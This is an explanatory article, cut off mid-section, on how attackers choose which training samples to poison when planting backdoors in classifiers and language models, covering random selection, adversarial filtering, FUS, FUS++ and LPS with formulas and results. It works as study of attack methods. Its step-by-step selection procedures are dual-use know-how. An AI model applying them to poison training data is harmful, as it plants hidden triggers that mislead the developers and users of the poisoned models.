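# Adversarial filtering and random selection of poisoned samples in backdoor attacks

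## Backdoor poisoning and the choice of samples to poison

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a trained machine-learning model shows only when its input contains a trigger, which is a pattern, phrase or condition that an attacker chose in advance. On all other inputs the model behaves as its owner expects, so ordinary testing rarely reveals the backdoor. An attacker can implant a backdoor by data poisoning, which means altering a small part of the training data and nothing else. This is possible because few developers make all of their own training data. They download public collections, buy from suppliers, pay outside annotators or scrape the web, and any of these sources can contain samples that someone has changed.

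Most research on these attacks is about how to design the trigger. A smaller body of work, which developed in the early 2020s, deals with which training samples to add it to.

### How the attack works

CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, holds 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes such as birds, frogs and trucks. Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to answer "bird" whenever a small pattern appears in the corner of a picture. The attacker picks 20 photographs that do not show birds, pastes the pattern into each, changes their labels to "bird", and replaces the originals with the altered copies. A victim then downloads the dataset and trains a classifier in the usual way. Thousands of similar frogs and trucks still have their correct labels, so the classifier does not learn to associate those objects with "bird". It learns to associate the pattern with "bird" instead, because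 the pattern is the only thing the 20 pictures have in common. The trained classifier still labels ordinary trucks correctly, but it labels a truck with the pattern as a bird.

A budget of 20 images is realistic for current research. *Diversity Matters* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) poisoned that many, or 0.04% of CIFAR-10. Early attacks poisoned a larger share of the training data. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the method using handwritten digits and noted that the attack worked even when only 10% of the training images were backdoored. It also poisoned a traffic-sign detector, which then misclassified more than 90% of stop signs bearing a small sticker as speed-limit signs. The detector's average accuracy on ordinary signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, depending on the sticker, compared with 90.0% for a clean detector.

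Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Backdoor Attack with A Learnable Poisoning Sample Selection Strategy*, divide the procedure into five steps. The attacker designs a trigger, selects the samples to poison, and fuses the trigger into them. The victim then trains a model on the data, and the attacker later gives the model an input containing the trigger. Selection does not change the trigger, so in principle an attacker can combine a selection method with many different triggers.

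The bird example is a dirty-label attack, in which the attacker changes the labels of the poisoned samples to the target. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) defines a clean-label attack as one in which the poisoned samples keep labels that are correct for their content. Dirty-label attacks require some access to the labelling process, as *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) points out, and they leave visible errors. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) trained a simple classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank a training set of 50,000 by how badly each label fitted. The 300 worst fits included about 20 of the 100 poisoned images, which were plainly mislabelled. A clean-label attacker would add the pattern only to images of real birds. These look correctly labelled, but the model learns less about the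 pattern from them because it can recognise a bird without it.

Attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy measure the outcome of an attack. ASR is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model shows the attacker's target behaviour. Turner and colleagues count only test images whose true label differs from the target, because a model can classify images of the target class correctly without responding to the trigger. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. It has to stay close to the accuracy of an unpoisoned model, or the victim may notice a problem and discard the model.

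Papers measure the size of the attack in two ways. The poisoning rate is the number of poisoned samples divided by the size of the whole training set. The mixing ratio, which Xia, Li and colleagues (2022) report instead in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks*, is the number of poisoned samples divided by the number of clean ones. If 500 poisoned images are added to 50,000 clean ones, the mixing ratio is 1% and the poisoning rate is 500/50,500, or about 0.99%. A mixing ratio of m corresponds to a poisoning rate of m/(1 + m), so the two are almost equal when few samples are poisoned. Attacks differ more substantially in what happens to the originals. Yang and colleagues replace them, as in the example above. Gu and colleagues add poisoned copies and keep the originals, so the model is trained on the same truck twice, once labelled as a truck and once, with the pattern, as a bird.

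For images, researchers usually expect a higher rate to give a higher ASR. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, treats this as common sense and reports tests at 10% and 1%. On a dataset of fixed size, though, the rate and the number of poisoned samples rise together, so such tests cannot separate their effects. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated them for language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, with larger datasets for the larger models, and tried to make each produce gibberish after a trigger. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, but 100 were not. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Their smaller experiments with a different target behaviour,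 and with fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model), had similar results. For language models, at least, a fixed number of samples describes how much poisoned data an attacker needs better than a percentage does.

### What the attacker knows and controls

In their survey *Backdoor Learning*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020) distinguish between victims who adopt someone else's dataset, training platform or finished model. Research on selection mostly assumes the dataset case, which gives the attacker the least power. The attacker can change the data but not the model's architecture, the training procedure or the system that later runs the model. The victim controls all of these and may clean the data before using it. In Gu and colleagues' earlier work, the attacker also ran the training, and in some of the digit experiments had to adjust the training settings before the poisoned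 model would learn properly.

Assumptions about the attacker's knowledge vary more widely. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed that the attacker knows nothing about the victim's model and cannot see the training data. In their face-recognition experiments, adding about 50 poisoned images to some 600,000 clean ones raised the ASR above 90%. Turner and colleagues generally assumed that the attacker knows the architecture and the training procedure. Xia and colleagues tested both a white-box attacker, who knows the victim's architecture, optimiser and training settings, and a black-box attacker, who has to guess them.

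Even the black-box attacker in these experiments has the clean training set. "Black-box" in this literature refers to the attacker's knowledge of the model and implies little about access to data. Selection requires a pool of candidates to compare, and most methods also require the data that the victim will train on, since the effect of a poisoned sample depends on what else the model learns. An attacker who knows as little as the one in Chen and colleagues' face-recognition work could poison samples at random but could not use most of the selection methods.

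To estimate which samples will matter, the attacker usually trains a surrogate model, a private stand-in for the victim's. Zhu and colleagues use one because the attacker cannot access the real target. Yang and colleagues avoid this training by comparing candidates with a publicly available, pretrained image network, which they never adapt to the victim's task. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who targets language models. This attacker may know nothing about the model's internals but can fine-tune it on a trial poison set, measure the attack success rate (ASR), and repeat this hundreds of times or more. That is a lot of access for someone who is supposed to control only a little training data, although commercial fine-tuning services make it more plausible.

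### Selection as an optimisation problem

Let C be the pool of candidates, which in the bird example means the 45,000 training images that do not show birds. Let k be the number of samples that the attacker may poison. For any subset S of C with k members, write f(S) for the model that the victim gets by training on the clean data together with the poisoned versions of the samples in S. The attacker's problem is then:

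maximise ASR(f(S)) over all S ⊂ C with |S| = k, subject to clean accuracy(f(S)) ≥ ε

Here ε is the lowest clean accuracy that the attacker will accept. Xia and colleagues stated the problem in essentially this form, but their training loss oddly averages the clean and the poisoned samples separately, which would give a few hundred poisoned images as much weight as the entire clean set. *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2023), an expanded study, instead averages over the mixed set, as a victim who cannot tell the samples apart would.

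The formula contains one optimisation inside another, because f(S) is itself the product of training. Finding the ASR for a set of samples therefore requires training a model on them and testing it. Each sample is also either in the set or out of it, so the attacker cannot improve a set by small continuous adjustments, the way training improves a model's parameters. Training also involves chance, so the same poison set can give different results in two runs. For this reason, Muhamed and colleagues used an unusually reproducible form of training for their main comparisons. With ordinary training, their results for a given set varied from run to run.

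Testing every possible set of samples would take too long. Muhamed and colleagues give the example of choosing 9 samples from 900 candidates, which allows about 10^21 sets. In their quickest experiment, which used a language model with 360 million parameters, one round of training and testing took about a minute. At that speed, a full search would take around two million billion years. In the bird example, there are roughly 5 × 10^74 ways to choose 20 images from 45,000. Every practical method is therefore an approximation, and at this scale a researcher can show that a selected set beats other sets but cannot check that it is the best one.

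### Random selection and the case against it

The usual baseline is random selection, which draws the k samples uniformly from all eligible ones. Gu and colleagues picked their images this way in 2017, and by 2019 Turner and colleagues described random choice as the first step in the standard attack. A random draw takes almost no computation and requires no surrogate model or guess about the victim. It also worked well enough that there was little pressure to replace it. In one version of the original digit attack, the model mislabelled over 99% of triggered images as intended. In 2023, Li and colleagues divided the attacker's work into selection, construction and poisoning, and observed that attempts to make poisoning more efficient had concentrated on construction, for instance on optimised triggers.

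Xia and colleagues object that random selection implicitly assumes that every poisoned sample contributes equally. This slightly overstates what attackers assume, since an attacker may well believe that samples differ but choose at random because they can't tell which are better. The objection applies more strongly to researchers who evaluate attacks. Results from random sets describe a typical draw, and if sets differ widely, a typical draw understates what a careful attacker could achieve with the same number of samples. Muhamed and colleagues tested three backdoor tasks on LLaMA-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, holding the trigger, the clean data and the number of poisoned samples fixed. The ASR ranged from 3% to 80% depending on the poison set. They had deliberately chosen the smallest number of poisoned samples they tested that gave a non-trivial ASR, because the choice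 of samples can matter most there.

An attacker who chooses well which samples to poison can get a higher ASR from the same number of samples, or the same ASR from fewer, which saves work and may lower the risk of exposure. The usual method is to score each candidate and take the best, and it provides either benefit only if four premises hold.

Samples must contribute unequally to the backdoor. The spread from 3% to 80% shows only that whole sets differ, and a set of individually good samples could still do badly in combination. Xia and colleagues look for differences between individual samples using forgetting events, which occur when the model misclassifies a sample that it had classified correctly earlier in training.

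The attacker must also be able to estimate a sample's contribution before the victim trains, because poisoned data usually cannot be recalled once it is released. The estimate therefore has to rely on material the attacker already has. In the Filtering-and-Updating Strategy of Xia and colleagues, for example, the attacker repeatedly trains a surrogate model, removes the poisoned samples with the fewest forgetting events, and draws random replacements from the pool.

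The estimate must also hold for a victim whose model and training settings the attacker doesn't know, and the evidence that it does is mixed. Samples that Xia and colleagues selected under one configuration still outperformed random ones when the architecture, optimiser, batch size or learning rate changed. But the 2023 study by Li and colleagues cites later work that found weaknesses in the same method when the attacker's data transformations and training settings differed from the victim's. Muhamed and colleagues tested poison sets chosen for LLaMA-3-8B on nine other language models. The best of ten selected sets beat the best of ten random ones on six of the nine models in two of the tasks, but on only four in the third.

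Finally, selecting samples by pointwise score assumes that their individual contributions add up. Each candidate is scored on its own, and an attacker who takes the k highest scores assumes that the k best samples make the best set. Yang and colleagues point out that high-scoring samples may resemble one another, so that several use up the poisoning budget teaching the model the same thing. More accurate scores would not fix this, because the error comes from treating the contributions as additive. An attacker can avoid the assumption by evaluating whole sets instead of single samples, but the search is then much harder.

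## What adversarial filtering is, and how it selects poison

The term "adversarial filtering" comes from research on benchmarks, the shared tests on which developers compare their models. The adversary is a classifier that the benchmark's builders train on a draft of their own data. They remove the items that this classifier handles easily, then repeat with a fresh classifier, so the share of hard items grows. A few years later, researchers studying backdoor attacks arrived at nearly the same procedure, which they use to select poisoned samples.

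### Filtering in benchmark building

Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) developed the technique for *SWAG*, a test of common sense. Each of its 113,000 multiple-choice questions gives the beginning of a video caption and four possible endings, one of which is right. People who write wrong answers for such tests tend to leave stylistic traces, such as a typical length or a preference for certain words. A model can use these traces to find the right answer without understanding the situation. Zellers and colleagues therefore had a language model write 1,023 wrong endings for each caption, then searched for the ones that a classifier could not distinguish from the real ending by style.

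The search starts with a small set of wrong endings for each caption. In every round, the builders split the captions at random, train a classifier on 80% of them, and apply it to the other 20%. A wrong ending is easy if the classifier scores it below the real one. The builders replace two easy endings per caption with unused ones that mislead the classifier. Over many rounds, the classifier's accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly the level of guessing. People still answered 88% of the finished questions correctly.

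This kind of filtering removes only the clues that the filtering model can detect. BERT, a stronger language model released soon afterwards, scored over 86% on SWAG. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) then repeated the filtering with BERT as the classifier. With wrong endings from the original generator, BERT's accuracy levelled off at around 75%, because even the best of those endings differed detectably from human writing. With endings from a better generator, it dropped below 30%. The result therefore depends on both the filtering model and the available candidates, just as an attacker's selection of poison depends on the surrogate model and the pool of images.

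AFLite is a lighter procedure that needs no generator. It starts from an existing dataset and only removes items. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, describe each round as follows. The builders split the data at random many times, train a simple classifier on one part of each split, and have it predict the labels of the rest. Every item then receives a predictability score:

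p(i) = correct predictions of item i ÷ all predictions of item i, counting only classifiers that did not train on i

The builders delete the items with the highest scores and start again. They stop when too few items exceed a chosen threshold or when the dataset has shrunk to a minimum size.

Le Bras and colleagues applied AFLite to SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which a model has to judge whether one sentence follows from the other. The accuracy of their strongest model fell from 92.6% to 62.6%. The smaller training set explains little of this drop, since a random subset of the same size gave 88.3%. Repetition also mattered, because accuracy fell only to 72.1% when they removed the most predictable items in a single pass with a single model. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the best model's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 63.5%.

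Human accuracy on SNLI fell too, from 88.1% to 77.8%, so the filter had removed some items that were just easy. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, ran a version of AFLite with 18 different filtering models. Human annotators had disagreed about the label on a disproportionate number of the surviving items. The filtered tests were also especially hard for models built on the same pretrained network as the filter. Difficulty therefore depends partly on which model is used to measure it, which is a problem for any attacker who has to guess what model the victim will train.

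### The Filtering-and-Updating Strategy

The Filtering-and-Updating Strategy (FUS) of Xia and colleagues runs a similar loop over poisoned samples. They believed it was the first method to make poisoning more efficient through selection, although an earlier attack, Sleeper Agent, had already selected samples by their gradients. They cite neither SWAG nor AFLite. They started from research on ordinary classifiers, including a 2018 study by Toneva and colleagues, which found that a model learns many training samples early and never forgets them, but repeatedly learns and forgets others. The forgettable samples seemed to have more influence on the boundary the model learns between classes. Xia and colleagues asked whether the same holds for poisoned samples, since a victim trains on them in the same way as on clean ones.

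To measure this, the attacker checks how the surrogate classifies each poisoned sample after every epoch, which is one pass through the training data. Let x′ be a poisoned sample, t the target label, E the number of epochs, and f_s the model after epoch s. The number of forgetting events is:

F(x′) = the number of epochs s from 1 to E − 1 for which f_s(x′) = t and f_{s+1}(x′) ≠ t

"Correct" here means that the model gives the attacker's label. Suppose the attacker has poisoned an image of a truck so that the model will call it a bird, and over six epochs the surrogate classifies it as truck, bird, bird, truck, bird, bird. The count is one, for the change from bird to truck between the third and fourth epochs. A sample that the surrogate never classifies as a bird also gets a count of zero, because it was never learned and so can't be forgotten. The formula treats such a sample as easy, although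 it is the hardest kind to learn. This probably matters little in practice, because most triggers are easy to learn.

FUS takes a mixing ratio r, a number of rounds N, and a share α of the pool to replace in each round. For a clean training set of size |D|, it works as follows:

1. Draw r × |D| candidates at random and add the trigger to them. These samples form the pool.
2. Train a surrogate from scratch on the clean data and the pool, and count the forgetting events of each poisoned sample.
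3. Discard the share α of the pool with the fewest forgetting events.
4. Draw the same number of new candidates at random, add the trigger, and put them in the pool.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until N rounds are complete, and use the resulting pool as the poison set.

By default, Xia and colleagues replace half of the pool in each of 10 rounds.

| | SWAG's filter | AFLite | FUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Machine-written wrong answers | Items in an existing dataset | Poisoned training samples |
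| Sign that an item is easy | The classifier scores it below the real answer | Classifiers predict its label without having trained on it | The surrogate seldom or never forgets it |
| Replacement | Candidates that mislead the classifier | None | Random candidates |
| Purpose | A test without stylistic clues | A dataset with fewer misleading shortcuts | A backdoor that needs fewer poisoned samples |

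All three procedures repeatedly train a model and remove the examples that are easy for it, but the benchmark builders' aim is almost the opposite of the attacker's. Benchmark builders want to keep models from learning a shortcut, such as a link between an answer's length and its correctness. A backdoor is itself a shortcut, from the trigger to the target label, and an attacker uses FUS to make a model learn it from as few samples as possible.

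The procedures also measure difficulty differently, which affects how they can choose replacements. SWAG's filter and AFLite test a classifier on items it did not train on, so one trained classifier can score any number of unused candidates. This allowed SWAG's filter to choose replacements already known to be hard. FUS relies on forgetting counts, which exist only for samples in the training data. An attacker who uses it can't tell how hard a new candidate is until the next round of training, and so has to draw replacements at random.

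Papers on poisoning mostly call this kind of procedure "sample selection" rather than "adversarial filtering". In security research, "filtering" can also mean a defense in which defenders search a training set for poisoned samples and delete them.

### Evidence from forgetting events

Xia and colleagues tested whether poisoned samples differ by poisoning CIFAR-10 at a mixing ratio of 5%, or 2,500 images, and training VGG-16, a standard image classifier. The model never forgot 66.1% of the poisoned samples, forgot 17.0% once, and forgot 16.9% at least twice. Li and colleagues repeated the measurement with the slightly smaller VGG-13 and found that, averaged over five runs, the model never forgot roughly 62%.

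These counts show that some poisoned samples are harder to retain than others. They do not show that the harder ones do more for the backdoor, so Xia and colleagues also tested what happens when samples are missing. They removed growing shares of the poison set, either at random or in order of forgetting events, starting with the fewest, and measured the ASR. Random removal lowered the ASR from the start. Ordered removal had three stages:

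- Up to about 40%, the ASR barely changed.
- Between 40% and 60%, it declined, although every sample removed so far had a count of zero.
- Beyond 60%, it fell rapidly as the removals reached the forgettable samples.

In the middle stage, removing more of the samples that the model never forgets weakens the attack, so at least some of them contribute to it. Many are probably redundant, which would let the attacker remove most but not all of them without harm. The attacker cannot use the forgetting count to choose which ones to keep, because they all have the same score. Li and colleagues also removed samples in the reverse order. Removing the most-forgotten samples first damaged the attack more than random removal did, as one would expect if forgettable samples contribute more.

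An attacker could therefore poison more samples than needed in a trial run, count the forgetting events, and keep the most-forgotten samples. Li and colleagues call this greedy selection and explain why it is hard to get right. An attacker who needs 500 samples and tries out 1,000 leaves nearly all of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10 untested. Trying out most of the dataset at once would solve that problem but distort the forgetting counts. When Xia and colleagues raised the mixing ratio, the model never forgot a larger number of samples, while the number it forgot more than once stayed about the same. They attribute this to the trigger being easy to learn. With more examples of it, the model learns the backdoor sooner and more firmly, so samples that would have been difficult in a small poison set become easy.

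A sample's difficulty therefore depends on how many other poisoned samples the model sees, so a useful measurement has to include about as many as the real attack will. For this reason, FUS never makes its pool larger than the final poison set, and searches more widely by changing which samples are in the pool.

Small pools also produce fewer ties. At a 5% ratio, about two thirds of the pool has a count of zero, so an attacker who discards half of it has to choose arbitrarily among samples with equal scores. At lower ratios the model forgets a larger proportion of the pool, so the ranking contains more information.

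### What the loop searches and what it returns

Suppose an attacker poisons CIFAR-10 at a mixing ratio of 1%. The pool then contains 500 samples, and the default settings replace 250 of them in each of 10 rounds. The attacker considers at most 500 + 10 × 250 = 3,000 candidates, or 6% of the 50,000 images. The true number is likely slightly lower, because the published algorithm draws replacements from all candidates and may redraw discarded ones. FUS therefore improves on its starting pool without considering most of the images. Each round also requires a full training run, so a wider search takes proportionally more computation.

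Every round, including the last, ends with a random refill, so the 250 samples added in round 10 enter the final poison set without any surrogate having trained on them. The attacker has therefore measured only 2,750 candidates, and half of the final set was chosen at random.

This affects how to read the experiment in which Xia and colleagues varied the replaced share α on CIFAR-10 with VGG-16. At a mixing ratio of 1%, the results were:

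| Replaced share α | Candidates tried, at most | Unmeasured samples in the final set | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 50 | 90.9% |
| 0.3 | 2,000 | 150 | 92.3% |
| 0.5 | 3,000 | 250 | 92.1% |
| 0.7 | 4,000 | 350 | 91.3% |
| 0.9 | 5,000 | 450 | 88.2% |
| 1.0 | 5,500 | 500 | 87.6% |

The middle columns follow from the published algorithm. Xia and colleagues conclude that a small α updates the pool too slowly and that a large one prevents the search from converging. The random refill is a simpler explanation for the bottom of the table. With α at 1.0, the loop discards everything it has measured and returns 500 random samples, so 87.6% is the result of random selection. With α at 0.9, only 50 samples have survived any filtering. A larger α both widens the search and makes more of the final set random, and the experiment cannot separate these effects.

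The number of rounds had a clearer effect. At a mixing ratio of 2%, the average ASR over 10 runs rose steadily up to 20 rounds, though the gains became smaller after about round 10. This supports the argument against greedy selection, which Xia and colleagues treat as equivalent to stopping after one round. Similarly, in the AFLite experiment, a single pass made SNLI harder and repeated passes made it harder still.

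### Results with and without knowledge of the victim

Xia and colleagues compared FUS with random selection on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-10, which consists of ten categories from ImageNet. The trigger was a picture blended faintly over the whole image. In the black-box tests, the victim used one of four architectures and one of two optimisers (the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters), and the batch size and learning rate also varied.

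| Dataset | Victim's training setup | Gain in ASR | Poisoned samples saved at equal ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Known | 2 to 5 points | 25% to 53% |
| CIFAR-10 | Unknown | 1 to 6 points | 14% to 59% |
| ImageNet-10 | Known | 4 to 5 points | 26% to 32% |
| ImageNet-10 | Unknown | 1 to 8 points | 9% to 49% |

The white-box curves compare the best of 3 FUS runs with the best of 30 random draws, which took the same computing time. This is a demanding baseline because picking the best of 30 random sets is itself a form of selection. In a separate experiment on four target classes, the best of 10 random sets beat the average by about one percentage point. The curves do not show how well a typical run of either method performs or how much the runs vary.

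The savings in samples look more impressive than the gains in ASR because each further point takes many more samples as an attack approaches 100%. A small advantage in ASR therefore corresponds to a large difference in sample count. The experiment with α shows this, with its fully random row as the baseline. At a ratio of 1.5%, or 750 samples, random selection reached 93.2% and FUS 96.6%. By interpolation between the measured points, FUS would need about 560 samples to match the random result, a saving of 25%. At 3.5%, or 1,750 samples, random selection reached 97.0% and FUS 99.1%. The gap was narrower, but FUS would need only about 840 samples to match random selection, a saving of 52%. An attacker who can poison only a few hundred samples should expect a saving closer to 25%.

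These are the developers' own measurements, and other groups later re-ran FUS under different conditions.

### Why the selected samples work

One possible explanation for the higher ASR is that FUS picks images that already resemble the target class. Li and colleagues found some evidence for this. When the target was "automobile", 19.6% of the selected images were trucks, the largest share of any class, and when the target was "truck", 18.8% were automobiles. If this were the reason, an attacker could skip the search and draw random images in the same class proportions.

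Both studies tested that shortcut, and it did not work. With "truck" as the target, Li and colleagues measured an ASR of 84.0% for uniform random selection, 83.7% for random selection with the class proportions of FUS, and 90.8% for FUS. The results for the other nine targets were similar. Whatever makes the selected images effective varies within a class.

How well the selected samples work also depends on the trigger. Li and colleagues selected samples using one trigger and then attacked with another. Samples they selected with one picture as the trigger also worked well with several others, but samples they selected with a different picture transferred poorly. Li and colleagues suspect that similar samples work well for similar triggers. An attacker who changes the trigger may therefore have to repeat the search, so selection may not combine freely with every trigger design.

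For a more general account, Li and colleagues turned to the curvature of the loss. The loss is the quantity that training reduces, a measure of how wrong the model's output is. Its gradient with respect to an image describes how the loss would respond to small changes in the pixels. Where the surface is strongly curved, this gradient changes quickly from one image to a nearby one. Computing the full curvature is expensive, so they compare the gradient at just two points, the clean image x and the same image with the trigger k added:

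γ(x) = ‖∇ₓL(x + k) − ∇ₓL(x)‖

A low γ means the loss surface is relatively smooth between the clean image and its poisoned version. Calculating γ takes only two backward passes (which compute gradients) through a trained network, so an attacker can score every image in the dataset without training on poisoned versions of all of them.

Samples selected by FUS had lower γ, on average, than random ones. To test whether low curvature is enough to make poisoned samples effective, Li and colleagues built several poison sets of 500 images and averaged the ASR over five runs. The 500 images with the lowest γ gave a higher ASR than the 500 with the highest, but both sets did worse than a random draw. Drawing 500 images at random from the 5,000 with the lowest γ gave a higher ASR than either random selection or FUS.

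Li and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity at the extreme end of the ranking, the same weakness that Yang and colleagues see in pointwise scores. The experiment does not measure diversity directly, but it shows that γ is a poor way to rank the best candidates. It works better as a coarse screen that removes bad ones. γ also only partly explains forgetting events. Earlier research on ordinary datasets found that low-curvature images are typically clean, well-centred examples of their class, and it is not obvious why a model would keep forgetting the poisoned versions of such images.

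### FUS++

Li and colleagues combined the curvature screen with the original loop and called the result FUS++. They also let the replaced share shrink as the search proceeds. In round n of N it is:

α = 0.5 − 0.4 × n/N

In the last round this gives 0.1, so the loop still ends by adding unmeasured random samples, but they make up 10% of the poison set instead of half. The change raised the average ASR only slightly. In plain FUS with 15 rounds, at a mixing ratio of 1% on CIFAR-10, the average was 91.6% with α fixed at 0.5, 92.1% with α fixed at 0.3, and 92.3% with the shrinking share. A partly random poison set apparently loses little, which would fit the idea that variety is useful in itself.

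In the first round of FUS++, the attacker trains a surrogate on a random pool, computes γ for every image, keeps the 10 × r × |D| images with the lowest values (5,000 at a ratio of 1%), and draws a new pool from them at random. Later rounds filter by forgetting events as before. Two rounds were enough, and further rounds slightly lowered the ASR.

With only two rounds, FUS++ is mainly a curvature screen followed by one round of adversarial filtering, and forgetting events have very little influence. The share of samples replaced has fallen to 0.1 by the second round, so the attacker replaces only 50 of 500 based on their forgetting counts. The other 450 are what remains of a random draw from the low-curvature images after the attacker removes the samples with the fewest forgetting events. In the published algorithm, the 50 replacements come from the full set of candidates, not the screened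 one.

Li and colleagues report an ASR of 92.3% for FUS++ on CIFAR-10 at a mixing ratio of 1%, compared with 87.1% for random selection. Both figures are averages over 16 training setups, only one of which matches the surrogate's. Plain FUS with the shrinking share also averaged 92.3%, and FUS++ did better than it in nine setups and worse in seven. On this evidence, the main benefit of FUS++ over plain FUS is speed, since it needs two rounds of training instead of 15.

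FUS++'s advantage also varied with the victim's optimiser. The attacker's surrogate used an optimiser called SGD. In the eight setups where the victim also used SGD, FUS++ beat random selection by about 7 points on average, even when the victim's architecture was different. In the eight where the victim used Adam, another common optimiser, the average gain was about 3 points, and in one of them FUS++ did slightly worse than random selection (89.1% against 89.6%). The gain was smaller partly because random selection already did better with Adam, which left less room for improvement. Still, Li and colleagues acknowledge that FUS++ struggles when the poisoning rate is low and the optimiser settings differ. On ImageNet-10, the only two setups without a clear advantage also used Adam, with the higher of its two learning rates.

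Li and colleagues found that FUS++ needed 50% to 65% fewer poisoned samples than random selection when the attacker knew the training setup, and about 20% to 60% fewer otherwise. They measured these reductions at the highest ASR that random selection reached, where ASR rises most slowly as samples are added and the percentages therefore tend to be largest. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.2% with FUS++ and 92.1% with random selection, and the differences on other datasets were equally small.

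Beyond dirty-label attacks on images, the benefit ranged from marginal to large. FUS++ raised the ASR by 7 to 17 points over random selection in a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, but by only about one point on AG News, a collection of news articles in four categories. On ESC-50, a set of environmental sound recordings, it raised the ASR from 77.0% to 80.1% at a mixing ratio of 6%. Li and colleagues also attacked a model that estimates age from a photograph, to make it output 20 whenever the trigger is present. Such a model outputs a number, not a class, so it has no forgetting events to count, and they added up every increase in a sample's loss from one epoch to the next instead. At a ratio of 1%, the typical distance between the model's output and 20 (the root-mean-square error) was 3.7 years with random selection and 2.0 with FUS++.

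Li and colleagues also ran the CIFAR-10 tests with an attacker who has only part of the training data. FUS++ reached an average ASR of 92.1% with half of the data, 90.6% with a third, and between 88% and 89% with a quarter, which is barely above the 87.1% for random selection. Plain FUS did slightly better with a quarter of the data, at 89.7%.

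## Other ways to estimate how much a sample contributes

Computing forgetting counts requires a full training run per round and covers only the samples in the pool. From 2023 onwards, several groups replaced these counts with quantities that an attacker can compute sooner, or for every candidate at once. Each group had a different idea of what makes a poisoned sample useful. For example, it might be useful because a half-trained model gets it wrong or because the trigger barely changes it.

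### A learnable mask

Zhu and colleagues optimise the choice of samples together with the surrogate. They give every training image a mask value m_i, which is 1 if the attacker poisons the image and 0 if not. Let x_i be a clean image with true label y_i, x′_i the same image with the trigger, t the target label, and ℓ the loss on a single sample. For a surrogate f with parameters θ, the training loss on a dataset of |D| images is then:

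L(θ, m) = (1/|D|) × Σᵢ [(1 − m_i) × ℓ(f(x_i), y_i) + m_i × ℓ(f(x′_i), t)]

Each image contributes one of the two terms, depending on its mask value. Learnable poisoning sample selection (LPS) looks for a solution to:

min over θ, max over m: L(θ, m)

The mask must select exactly as many images as the attacker may poison, with none from the target class and the same share of every other class.

Minimising over θ is ordinary training, while maximising over m finds the poison set on which the current surrogate does worst. Zhu and colleagues suppose that if a model can learn the backdoor from hard samples, the backdoor will also work on easier ones at test time.

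The maximisation looks difficult, given the number of possible masks, but it reduces to sorting. Poisoning image i changes the total loss by an amount proportional to:

h_i = ℓ(f(x′_i), t) − ℓ(f(x_i), y_i)

The value h_i is high when the surrogate classifies the clean image easily but does not yet respond to the trigger when it is added to that image. Because h_i does not depend on which other images are in the set, the attacker ranks the images of each class by h_i and takes the top ones. The attacker then trains the surrogate for one epoch with the new mask, ranks the images again, and repeats this 15 times.

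LPS avoids one of the main limits of FUS. A surrogate can compute h_i even for images it was not trained on with the trigger, so every round covers all the candidates, and the replacements are already known to be hard. LPS also needs much less training, with 15 surrogate epochs in total compared with 10 rounds of 60 epochs for FUS in the same experiments.

The surrogate trains on the selected images right after each selection, which lowers their h_i. This is a weakness because the set may change a lot from round to round, and the result depends on when the attacker stops. Zhu and colleagues tried between 1 and 50 rounds and found that the ASR was high and stable between 10 and 20.

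They selected samples with ResNet-18 and attacked ResNet-34, a deeper version of the same architecture, using the same optimiser, batch size and learning rate for both. The table gives the average ASR over three runs on CIFAR-10, for a small patch and for a picture blended over the whole image:

| Poisoned images | Patch, random | Patch, LPS | Blended, random | Blended, LPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
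| 27 | 0.9% | 0.8% | 8.9% | 9.1% |
| 54 | 1.7% | 5.7% | 23.7% | 29.8% |
| 108 | 62.6% | 76.4% | 50.7% | 64.6% |
| 216 | 81.7% | 85.8% | 75.7% | 87.2% |
| 432 | 89.2% | 91.6% | 89.5% | 97.5% |

With 27 poisoned images, LPS made no difference. Zhu and colleagues suggest that so few samples carry too little information to implant the backdoor, whichever ones the attacker picks. LPS helped most with 108 images, where an attack using randomly chosen images works about half the time.

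The gap between random selection and LPS was larger in one other setting and smaller in another. In an attack that shifts every class to the next one instead of using a single target, random selection reached 0.9% at a poisoning rate of 0.216%, while LPS reached 36.6%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, the patch attack at a poisoning rate of about 1% reached 60.5% with random selection and 61.2% with LPS, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

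The ranking by h_i accounts for only part of the gain. In a separate test of the patch attack with 108 images, full LPS reached an ASR of 80.6%. The ASR fell to 75.3% when Zhu and colleagues allowed images from the target class, and to 71.5% when they dropped the equal shares as well. The model learns less about the trigger from images of the target class, as in a clean-label attack. The equal shares matter because a ranking by loss alone can select mostly from a few classes.

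### Distance from the target label

*Computation and Data Efficient Backdoor Attacks* (Wu, Han and colleagues) keeps the loop of FUS but changes the score. In each training step, a sample with a larger gradient changes the model's parameters more, so the attacker would ideally choose the poisoned samples with the largest gradients.

For a standard classifier, the gradient of a poisoned sample breaks down as follows:

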